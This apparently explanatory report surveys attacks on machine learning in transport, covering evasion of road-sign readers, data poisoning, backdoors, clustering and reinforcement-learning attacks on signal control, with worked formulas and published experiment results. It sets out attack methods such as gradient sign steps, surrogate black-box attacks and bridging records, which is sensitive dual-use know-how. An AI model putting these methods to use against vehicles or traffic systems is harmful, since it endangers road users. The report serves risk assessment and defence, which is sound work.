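# Attacks on machine learning in transport: the evidence from training, testing and deployment

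## Learning systems in transport and the stages at which they can be attacked

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Cars use it to read signs and find lane markings, transit agencies use it to predict when a bus will leave, and cities use it to count vehicles and time signals. Because the behaviour comes from data, someone who can alter the data, the model or the scene in front of a camera may be able to alter the behaviour too, sometimes without breaking into any computer. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute, NIST, sets out a common vocabulary for the field and sorts attacks by the kind of learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

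### Three kinds of learning

Road sign recognition uses supervised learning, which means training a model on examples labelled with the correct answer. People collect photographs of signs and label each one with the sign's name. A training program runs the photographs through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference, repeating the process many thousands of times. The trained model takes a new photograph and returns one sign from a fixed list. This method assumes that the training examples are representative of later cases, as Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) state in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*. An attacker can break this assumption by corrupting the training examples or by making the later cases unlike them.

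A city that wants to know how its residents travel usually has no labels. It has a great many trips, each with a start, an end and a time of day. Unsupervised learning finds structure in data of this sort. A clustering algorithm puts similar trips together, and an analyst looks at the groups afterwards and decides that one of them is probably the school run. Anomaly detection belongs to the same family. Some vehicles send road infrastructure a connected-vehicle report, a message that gives their position, speed or place in a queue, and a detector built on ordinary reports can flag one that does not fit, such as a car that appears to jump 300 metres in a second. Such a detector can fail in two directions. Xiong and colleagues describe both for systems that guard computer networks: an attacker may want an intrusion to pass unflagged, or may want so many false alarms that operators stop reading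 them. There is a further weakness in having no labels, which is that nobody has certified the "ordinary" data as honest. (Self-supervised learning, where the data supply their own targets, for instance by hiding part of an image and training the model to fill it in, counts as unsupervised in what follows.)

Signal timing fits neither pattern, because nobody can say in advance which green light is the right one. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. At each step the controller receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. For example, it might observe the queue on each approach, give the northbound lanes a green light, and receive as its reward the negative of all drivers' total waiting time. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, which is usually a neural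 network. The Coalition for Reimagined Mobility's *AI in Motion* (2025), a report in favour of faster deployment of the technology, cites simulations in which such controllers cut average delay by more than 30 per cent compared with conventional methods. The controller's own actions produce the observations and rewards it is trained on, so nobody can inspect these data beforehand, and anyone who distorts them during training also distorts the policy.

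### From data collection to update

To build a sign reader, a carmaker or its supplier collects images and has people label them, or starts from a model that another firm has already trained. It then trains the model. Before release, engineers test the model on images kept out of training, and perhaps also in simulators and on closed tracks. The maker then deploys the model in cars on public roads, and later gathers new images, retrains it and sends out an update. Xiong and colleagues divide this sequence into finer steps and list attacks throughout it: poisoning of the training set and the test set, altered inputs once the model is in use, theft of the finished model, and poisoning again at retraining.

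In this report, testing means checks before release, as it does to engineers and most readers, and deployment means use. In research papers, "test time" usually means any moment after training, including when a car is travelling at speed on a motorway. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) describes attacks that cause misclassification "at test time", with street signs as the example and public safety as the concern. Similarly, the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as a modified "testing sample" that causes an error at deployment time. This usage comes from the laboratory, where a held-out test set represents the conditions a system will meet in use. Specialists understand it, but outsiders may think that an approval test would have caught a "test-time attack".

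Vassilev and colleagues divide a model's life into only training and deployment, and they observe that the literature mostly does the same. Testing before release still deserves its own stage, because a model must pass it to be released. An attacker can get a bad model through testing by corrupting the test set or planting a fault that no test triggers.

Training and deployment can also overlap. The Coalition for Reimagined Mobility describes a two-year pilot, which ended in 2021, at the transit agency that runs buses over the Golden Gate Bridge. The system took in live and past departure times and retrained its models continuously. According to the vendor, the accuracy of departure estimates at peak congestion rose from 49 to over 87 per cent. Each day's records were used both to forecast that day's departures and to retrain the models. False records in such a system would therefore affect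 later forecasts as well as that day's, because the models would be trained on them.

Outside transport, attackers have already poisoned models by exploiting the fact that they keep updating after release. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect are all of this kind: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. The example closest to transport is a research attack on detectors that monitor industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on recent plant data because normal readings drift, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors during that period can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. A traffic detector retrained in the same way would presumably have the same weakness. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri make a similar point about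 roads in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Tampering with a physical object normally counts as an attack on a finished model, but it becomes poisoning if the system is still learning from what its cameras record.

Descriptions of "adaptive" signals tend to blur the difference between adapting and learning. A signal controller with a fixed policy adapts minute by minute, giving longer greens to longer queues, but the policy itself does not change. False queue reports would therefore mislead it only for as long as they lasted. A controller is still in training only if it also revises its policy from queue reports.

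### The main types of attack

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the usual formal definition, the attacker starts from an input *x*₀ and looks for a perturbation *δ*, smaller than some bound *ε*, such that the model assigns *x*₀ + *δ* to a class of the attacker's choice while a person sees no difference. Such a perturbation often exists. Stickers on a sign fit this definition loosely, because people can see them but still read the sign correctly. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre, gives two examples using a sign-recognition model. In the first, a sticker-like pattern in the image made the model read "keep right"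 as "priority road". In the second, a faint perturbation across an entire image of two signs made the model report more than a hundred. The first is what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, a wrong output that suits the attacker. The second is closer to an availability breakdown, in which the system stops being useful to anyone.

Poisoning happens while the model is learning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, which works in principle against every kind of learning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. This is mainly a danger where many participants send updates to one shared model, or where a supplier delivers the model ready-made. Some poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and ordinary accuracy figures will usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a handful of chosen inputs,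 and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against". In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels. An honest annotator labels the examples correctly, and the attacker corrupts the model through subtle changes to the examples themselves.

A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. BadNets, the original demonstration on images, dates from 2017. It added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it gave the same wrong answer for any later image with the patch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs after release. They are also the clearest case for treating testing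 as a separate stage, since a backdoored model can score well on any test set that lacks the trigger.

Two other families of attack matter here mostly as preparation or side effect. In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its structure or to train a surrogate model that imitates it. Even an inexact copy can help the attacker design an evasion attack. Privacy attacks target the training data. Membership inference, for example, tries to establish whether a given record was in the training set, which is a privacy concern when the records are people's daily journeys.

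### What a threat model states

The claim that sign readers are vulnerable has no definite meaning without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, the attacker might want cars of one make to miss a particular stop sign. They have never seen the software but own a car of that make, and they can put stickers on the sign but cannot touch anyone else's vehicle.

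An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, with full access to the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, or less. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case. That worst case should include an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. As Xiong and colleagues point out, everybody knows that a car's sign reader works on pictures of road signs.

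Marchiori and colleagues compared laboratory assumptions with what an attacker on a real road could plausibly have. The published evasion attacks they reviewed needed one or more of four things: the model's parameters, its outputs, direct access to the image stream inside the car, or a physical object on a road where the target will drive. They argue that real attackers will seldom know the architecture or the training data, will struggle to tamper with sensors, and have to cope with changing weather and traffic. They add that attacks computed on a surrogate model often do worse than crude manipulation of the input. A study outside transport, described by Vassilev and colleagues, gives this some support. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping,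 masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

Marchiori and colleagues leave poisoning out of their comparison because, they argue, carmakers will have to produce their own datasets and check them by hand. That reason seems inadequate, since Dede and colleagues count models pre-trained by third parties as part of the automotive supply chain, and a carmaker that buys one relies on data it never checked. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work in which an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on, though this matters for a car only if its maker or a supplier uses such data. They concede that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice.

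### Levels of automation, and traffic operation versus planning

How much harm a model's wrong output can do depends on what can stop it from affecting the vehicle. The engineering body SAE defines six levels of automation for cars, which Marchiori and colleagues summarise. At level 0, the car only gives warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. At level 1 it can steer or control speed, and at level 2 it can do both at once. Levels 0 to 2 are called driver support or driver assistance, and a human remains responsible throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the human must take over when the system asks. Level 4 covers driverless taxis within a mapped area, and level 5 would be a car that needs no driver anywhere. Cars at levels 4 and 5 may have no steering wheel or pedals.

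Marchiori and colleagues judge that attacks become more feasible as the level of automation rises, because more automated parts offer more ways in. They also judge that a human driver is a useful fallback up to level 3. Their paper is a work in progress, and they base both judgements on reasoning from the literature rather than on measurement. The fallback works only if the driver is watching and has time to react, and a sudden brake or swerve may leave little time.

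Cities use learning systems on two timescales. In daily operation, the systems time signals, detect incidents and reroute traffic, often from a traffic management centre. In planning, they forecast demand under different policies and land uses to help decide which roads to build and where buses should run. A false report that misleads an operational system can cause a queue within minutes, though engineers may notice it and clear it. False patterns in planning data have no effect unless they go undetected through analysis, consultation and budgeting, but the effects may then last for decades.

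### Nine openings, and why the kind of evidence matters

The grid below sets the kinds of learning against the stages of a system's life, and is filled in with the transport tasks above. Its cells list openings that an attacker might use, not attacks that anyone has shown to work.

| | Training | Testing before release | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (sign recognition) | False images or labels; a planted backdoor | A corrupted test set; a trigger that no test image contains | An altered sign or camera image |
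| Unsupervised (trip groups, abnormal messages) | False records that pass for ordinary traffic | A reference set of "normal" messages that already includes false ones | Messages shaped to look ordinary, or to cause floods of alarms |
| Reinforcement (signal timing) | Distorted observations or rewards | Test scenarios that leave out the attacker's pattern | False queue or position reports |

A model that keeps learning after release belongs in both the training and deployment columns. Dede and colleagues concluded in 2021 that security checks on such components must continue throughout their life, because a model may change after passing one.

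The strength of the evidence that an attack poses a real danger depends on how the attack was studied. Mathematical theory can show that an attack must exist under stated assumptions, without showing that anyone could carry it out. A dataset experiment in which a model misreads an image shows a model-level effect, meaning a wrong output from one component. The car may still act correctly, because it receives many images of the same sign and may be able to check them against a map or another sensor. A simulation can follow the error through to the steering, but only in a world that its designers built. If a real car on a track turns the wrong way, that is a system-level effect for that car and set-up, and a test on a production car shows that the weakness reached customers. A recorded incident proves that someone had the motive and the means, but is little evidence of how often such attacks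 happen. Expert assessment fills gaps where nobody has measured anything, but is only as reliable as the experts' grounds for it. The meaning of the attack success rate, the most common number in the field, depends on what counts as an attempt: success on 90 per cent of single images is a much weaker result than success on 90 per cent of drives. In a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that scores on standard image benchmarks often overstate real-world safety. They also report that most defences, including those made for autonomous systems, have been evaluated mainly at the perception layer, without systematic checks of the effects on planning and control.

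## What theory says about attacking each kind of learning

Theorists treat an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses, from the changes they can make, the one that does the most damage by some numerical measure. The attacker can change different things in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and the damage spreads to the output in different ways. Small numerical examples illustrate most of this, including how much the damage depends on the limits set on the attacker.

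### Evasion as many small changes

Let *f* be a finished model, *x* an input such as a photograph, and *y* the right answer. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the output is. If the attacker may change each number in the input by at most *ε*, an evasion attack is a solution to this problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "priority road", minimises the loss for that answer instead.

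A photograph has far too many pixels for anyone to try every combination of changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a shortcut. Close to *x*, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line in each input, so that

*L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*δ*ₙ

where *g*ᵢ, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises as input *i* rises. The attacker can now deal with each term separately. Where *g*ᵢ is positive, the largest permitted increase comes from *δ*ᵢ = *ε*, and where it is negative, from *δ*ᵢ = −*ε*. Together these choices make up the fast gradient sign step:

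*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The attacker gets the gradient from backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, so the step is cheap.

For a linear model the shortcut is exact. For example, a model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, add up the results, and report a stop sign if the total score is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an image scores 0.6. Moving each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0, to −0.4, so the model no longer reports a stop sign. Each input contributes only 0.001 to the fall. With ten inputs and weights of the same size, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.01. The effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, provided that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added.

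Random noise of the same size is almost harmless because its effects mostly cancel. If each input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.03. A sign reader that copes well with a grainy camera may therefore have no resistance to an attacker. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise added, it still misclassified between 86 and 90 per cent of adversarial examples, about the same as a network trained without the noise.

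Their other measurements used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A logistic regression model, which is linear apart from a final squashing of the score, misclassified 1.6 per cent of 3s and 7s. A gradient sign step of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A step of only 0.007 changed a large image classifier's answer on a photograph.

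Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their attack has held up better than this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network is linear in the region around an input. If that were true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same linear piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network switched between pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear approximation finds damaging changes even where the network is not linear, but the reason deep networks are so easy to fool is not fully settled.

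A more patient attacker takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) places this search inside a larger problem, in which the developer chooses the model's parameters to minimise the very loss that the attacker maximises. In practice the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the results. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though only against the single-step attack it had trained on. (Certified defences aim higher, at a proof that no change within the bound alters the output.)

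Computing any of these gradients requires white-box access, but changes computed on a surrogate model often work on the target model too, because different models tend to misclassify the same examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested one network's adversarial examples on another, the second network misclassified 40.9 per cent of them. In the opposite direction the figure was 19.6 per cent, so the success of a transferred attack depends heavily on which models are the surrogate and the target.

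### Poisoning through someone else's training

A poisoner adds false examples *P* to the honest training data *D*. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes the usual formulation, which has one optimisation inside another:

choose *P* to maximise *L*(clean data, *w*\*), where *w*\* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* and *P* together, *w*)

The inner line is ordinary training by an unsuspecting developer, and *w*\* stands for the resulting parameters. The outer line is the attack. If the outer loss covers all clean data, the attacker is trying to degrade the model in general. A loss on one chosen image gives targeted poisoning, and a loss on images that carry a trigger gives a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks by whether the attacker can alter a training example's label, its input, or both.

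Estimating the usual speed on a road is about the smallest possible case of training. Suppose a traffic centre receives 100 reports and every honest vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h. The mean minimises the sum of squared differences from the reports. If five of the reports are false zeros, the mean falls to (95 × 40 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 38 km/h. The median, the middle report when they are sorted by speed, minimises the sum of absolute differences and stays at 40 km/h. An attacker would have to control half of the reports to change the median.

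The most damaging false report depends on which speeds the system accepts. If it accepts any speed from 0 to 130 km/h, five reports of 130 raise the mean to 44.5. This is a bigger error than five zeros cause, because 130 is further from 40 than 0 is. The five false reports would also have shifted the median slightly if the honest speeds had been spread out. A drawback of the median is that it would have ignored five vehicles that really had stopped.

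No such formula exists for a neural network. A false example does damage only through the trained parameters, so to improve the example, the attacker must work out how changing it would change those parameters. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes three ways to approximate this. The influence method uses the second derivatives of the training loss to estimate how the parameters respond to a tiny change in one example. Another method, which dates from attacks on support vector machines in 2012, replaces the training problem with the equations that hold at its solution. The back-gradient method runs a limited number of training steps and then differentiates backwards through them.

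*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the last of these as the first poisoning attack that could target neural networks without a surrogate. However, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the 2017 work applied the method only to a single-layer network. Later researchers scaled the method up to realistic networks. The same survey describes gradient alignment, which takes less computation. The attacker adjusts the false examples so that ordinary training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as training directly for the attacker's goal would.

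So the theory of poisoning is weaker than the theory of evasion. Exact solutions exist for simple models, and everything else is an approximation. A successful approximate attack shows that the damage can be at least that bad. A failed one shows very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Poisoning also costs the attacker more computation, as *Wild Patterns* notes, since each improvement to the false data requires the model to be trained again. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues observe that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise a few poisoned examples without losing much accuracy elsewhere, which suits an attacker who wants one specific error and otherwise normal behaviour. (Whether a backdoor can be impossible to detect even in principle is a separate question, and one for whoever has to approve the model.)

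### Clustering, where one record can redraw the groups

Clustering has no right answers to compare against, so the natural measure of an attack's damage is how much the groups differ from those the clean data would have produced.

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, splits records into a fixed number of groups. It tries to minimise the squared error, which is the sum of squared distances between the records and the average of their group. Take six trips with lengths, rounded to the nearest kilometre, of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. With two groups, the best split separates the three short trips from the three long ones, for a squared error of 4. Suppose someone adds a false trip of 100 km. If the short and long trips stay apart and the false trip joins the long ones, the squared error rises to about 5,945. If all six real trips share one group and the false trip is alone in the other, the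 squared error is only 154. The best split therefore merges the two real groups, and an analyst would no longer see the difference between short local trips and longer commutes.

The false trip need not be so extreme. The real groups stay separate when it is 25 km long but merge when it is 26 km, so a filter that rejects only absurd distances would not help. Measuring absolute distances from each group's median, the remedy in the speed example, would not help either. Merging the real trips gives a total distance of 30, while keeping them apart gives 93, so the algorithm still merges them. This happens because the algorithm has only two groups and reduces its error most by giving one to the false record. Allowing a third group separates the real trips and brings the squared error back to 4, but a second false record could then occupy the extra group.

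Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, give a general model of this kind of attack. They distinguish poisoning, where the attacker tries to spoil the grouping as a whole, from obfuscation, where the attacker tries to hide certain records inside an existing group. In poisoning, the attacker adds up to *m* records, chosen to maximise the distance between the old grouping and the new one. When each record belongs to exactly one group, that distance grows with the number of pairs of honest records that are together in one grouping and separate in the other. In obfuscation, the attacker chooses a target grouping and alters their own records, each by no more than a set amount, to bring the result as close to the target as possible. Biggio and colleagues note that clustering has no separate test phase, because the algorithm groups the data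 it receives, so any attack on the result is also an attack on that data.

They also confine added records to a fixed range, such as the range of the honest data. This limit rules out the 100 km trip, and no single added trip between 0 and 12 km can make the two real groups merge.

Biggio and colleagues studied the case of single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. It is easy to attack because a record placed between two groups acts as a bridge and joins them. They added such bridges one at a time, assuming the attacker had complete knowledge of the data and the algorithm. On 80 artificial points, 20 added records turned four groups into between 7 and 14. On 475 samples of malicious software, 25 added records, or about 5 per cent, turned roughly nine groups into 20 to 25. On 990 images of handwritten digits, added records amounting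 to 0.2 per cent of the data, about two images, raised the number of groups from three to the permitted maximum of 100.

Random false records did not affect how the digits were grouped, because the algorithm gave each record a group of its own. As with evasion, a large number of inputs protects against accidents but helps a careful attacker. The obfuscation attack also worked on the digits. Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of a 3 until they fell into the group of 6s, at which point they still looked much like 3s. Larger alterations were less successful because the images stopped acting as bridges for one another.

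It is uncertain how far these results extend to other algorithms. Biggio and colleagues thought that methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation. The trip example is consistent with this when their range limit applies, but without the limit one record is enough to poison k-means. They also warn that the output of k-means depends so much on its starting point that its response to altered data is very hard to predict, and the program may not return the best split anyway. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) later proved that an attacker can alter one record in k-means and cause other, unaltered records to change groups. This can happen even if the attacker does not know exactly how the algorithm measures distance.

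A related attack adds false records to an anomaly detector's training data until the detector treats them as normal. For example, a detector might learn from 100 speed reports and flag any speed more than three standard deviations from their mean. If 95 reports are 40 km/h and five are false zeros, the detector accepts speeds from about 12 to 64 km/h and still flags a zero. If 11 of the 100 are false zeros, the mean drops to 35.6 km/h and the standard deviation grows to 12.5 km/h, so the detector accepts a zero.

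### Reinforcement learning, where losses accumulate

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward *r* for each step, and a discount *γ* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

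*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that receives a reward for getting closer to its destination and a penalty for a collision.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to this model. When the true state is *s*, the attacker shows the controller a false state *ν*(*s*), chosen from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The controller bases its action on the false state, but the effect of that action depends on the true one. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. If the reported position is slightly off, a route that looks safe can run into a wall. For a traffic signal, *B*(*s*) might contain every set of queue lengths within three vehicles of the true ones.

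Small errors can add up to a large loss. Suppose that false observations make the controller's action worse by 0.2 at every step. With a discount of 0.99, the total loss is 0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. The attack's duration matters as much as the size of each error, and if the attack stops after ten steps, the loss is only about 1.9. But this sum treats the loss from each bad action as separate, and in traffic one bad action may affect later steps. A queue that forms during those ten steps has to clear afterwards, so simulated traffic signals are a better guide here than the formula. A collision in the first step could wipe out all later reward.

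Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem, in which the attacker's action is the choice of false observation and its reward is the controller's loss. An attacker could therefore use reinforcement learning to find an attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same idea for defence, training the controller and attacker in alternation.

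Finding the best defence is harder, because a single optimal policy, the usual goal of reinforcement learning, may not exist once an attacker controls the observations. Zhang and colleagues built an example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker may show any state in place of any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns 1 at every step without an attack, for a discounted total of 100. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that chooses actions at random, whatever state it is shown, earns 50 with or without the attack. Always choosing the first action earns 100 from two of the starting states and nothing from the third, so no policy is best from every starting state. The example is deliberately harsh, as few real attackers could make any state look like any other.

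There is also an upper limit on the damage. Zhang and colleagues showed that the loss is at most *α* times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions), where

*α* = 2[1 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)²] × the largest possible reward

This guarantee is nearly useless numerically. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, *α* is 19,802, but the controller can never lose more than 100 in total. The limit is therefore informative only if the attacker cannot shift the probabilities by more than about 0.005.

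Its form was still the basis for a useful training method, which penalises the controller whenever similar observations lead to different actions. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a standard controller scored 21 normally and −21 when Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255. A controller trained with the penalty scored 21 in both cases. A controller trained on attacked images, an approach borrowed from supervised learning, did much worse. It averaged 10 without an attack and −21 under one.

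An attacker can target rewards during training. The problem has the same two levels as data poisoning. The controller learns the policy that is best for the falsified rewards, and the attacker chooses the falsification, within some limit, to make that policy do badly on the true rewards. Suppose a signal controller has two timing plans, and the first gives a true reward that is 0.2 higher per step. If the attacker lowers the recorded reward by 0.3 each time the controller tries the first plan, the second looks better by 0.1 and training settles on it. In this simple setting, where the choice of plan does not affect later traffic, the true loss per step is smaller than the falsification that caused it. However, the attacker can stop falsifying rewards when training ends, while the controller keeps losing 0.2 per step until someone retrains it. If no one does, the loss totals 20 at a discount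 factor of 0.99.

By the same reasoning, a false reward is harmless if it shifts the reward for every action equally. A faulty sensor that overstates every driver's waiting time by the same amount under both plans makes them look equally worse, so the choice between them doesn't change. To change it, an attacker has to distort the comparison between actions. Demontis and colleagues list more ambitious aims for an attack during training, including making the system learn a complete policy of the attacker's choice and planting a backdoor that changes the policy only for certain observations. They caution that researchers have tried only some of the known classifier attacks on reinforcement learning, because adapting them is not straightforward.

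### Impossible changes and harmless errors

The bound *ε* in the evasion problem is mathematically convenient but fits roadside attacks badly, because it allows faint changes across the whole picture and excludes large changes to a small part of it. A gradient sign step alters every pixel, including the sky, while an attacker with stickers can change only the road sign. If the attacker can affect 100 of the 1,000 inputs in the linear example, changes of 0.1 lower the score from 0.6 to 0.5, and the classification doesn't change. Changing it would take more than 0.6 in each of those inputs. A black sticker on a white sign may achieve that, but it has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes.

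Biggio and colleagues call the equivalent difficulty for data the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attacker calculates the desired measurements, then must produce a real object or record that has them. This was easy in their experiments, because they could translate the measurements directly into altered samples. It is harder with a false vehicle in a traffic system, because its reported speed has to agree with its successive positions and perhaps with what a camera at the junction records.

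Even a feasible attack may change an output without any practical effect. A car waiting behind another car is not harmed by misreading a stop sign. In the model used by Zhang and colleagues, a false observation does no harm if it leads to the same action. In the speed example, if the traffic centre declares congestion below 30 km/h, lowering the mean from 40 to 38 triggers no response. An attacker would need 26 false zeros in every 100 reports to set off a false alarm, although five would be enough on a road where honest vehicles are already down to 31 km/h.

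## Dataset experiments on road-scene models trained with labels

Much of the evidence about attacks on road-scene models comes from experiments on public datasets. A research team trains a model on one part of a labelled image collection and measures its accuracy on another part. The team then alters either the images the model classifies or the images it learns from, and measures the accuracy again. Such experiments are cheap, safe and easy to repeat because they run entirely on computers.

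Experiments on road signs usually use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training photographs and 12,630 test photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Many teams studying whole scenes use nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes recorded by six cameras and a laser scanner on a car.

### Early attacks on sign and steering models

Computing a gradient sign step normally requires access to the model's internals. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a surrogate model instead. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), this was the first black-box attack on a sign classifier.

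The attacker could submit images to the target model but see only the label it returned for each. The attacker started with 500 or 1,000 GTSRB photographs, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the results. Next, the attacker made a copy of every image, altered slightly in a direction that changed the surrogate's output, and had the target label the copies too. After six rounds of this, the attacker altered images of signs using gradient sign steps computed on the surrogate and tested them on the target.

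With a step of 0.3, the target misread between 64.24 and 69.03 per cent of the altered signs, depending on the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values by their standard deviation, so 0.3 is probably in those units and not a share of the full brightness range. They considered the change hard for people to notice. The surrogates read only about 60 to 71 per cent of signs correctly, and the least accurate was at least as useful to the attacker as the others.

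The attack needed many queries, though. The image collection doubles in each round, so 500 starting images lead to 32,000 queries by the paper's formula. That is feasible with an online service, and random sampling can reduce the number. To query a car that shows the driver which sign it has read, someone would have to hold thousands of pictures in front of its camera. Papernot and colleagues also trained the target model themselves. Their better-known figure of 84.24 per cent, against a commercial service whose workings they could not see, is for handwritten digits.

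In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked models that choose a steering direction and models that predict the steering angle as a number. They used 33,608 images from a competition run by the online school Udacity, in which entrants predicted a car's steering angle from its centre camera. Two networks classified the images as left, straight or right, with accuracies of 90 and 86 per cent. With full access to these networks, the researchers looked for the smallest change to each of 300 images that would make a network choose each of the two wrong directions. They measured the change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

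A distance of 0.82 was enough for every attempt on the smaller network to succeed. An image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours has 49,152 values, so spreading that distance evenly would change each value by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly one step of brightness in an ordinary digital photograph. The larger network needed a distance of 121.01, which Chernikova and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. Spread evenly on the same scale, that distance would change every value by more than half the brightness range and leave little of the picture, yet they report that the altered images look very similar to the originals. The two distances may be on different scales, and if so, they are not evidence that the larger network was more robust.

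For the steering angle, they reported the squared error. The attack multiplied it by 69 in the worst of 100 images and by 2.43 in the median image, so the error itself grew by factors of about 8 and 1.6. In one example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The effect of a two-degree change depends on the car's speed and on how long the error lasts, neither of which can be determined from a single image. The threat model also makes a strong assumption, that the attacker already controls one of the car's electronic control units and can send false camera images over its internal network. Someone with that access may have simpler ways to interfere with the steering.

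### Recent results on signs and on multi-camera perception

Traffic-sign classifiers were still easy to fool in 2025. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked networks trained on GTSRB by altering images in many small gradient steps. When no pixel could change by more than 0.03, the accuracy of AlexNet, an architecture from 2012, fell by 47.38 per cent. They then had three different networks vote, giving more weight to those whose usual mistakes were less dangerous. Misreading a 20 km/h limit as 70 is much worse than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing, but both count equally in a plain error rate. The vote withstood the attacks better than single networks did, but this advantage depends on the networks making different mistakes, and attacks that transfer between models tend to make them fail together.

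*The Outline of Deception* (2025) restricts the change to patches along the edge of a sign to try to keep it inconspicuous. On TSRD, a Chinese sign dataset, the attack succeeded on 89.23 per cent of images against a small network called MobileNet and on 91.95 per cent against ResNet18, with full access to each model. Both figures are for digital images.

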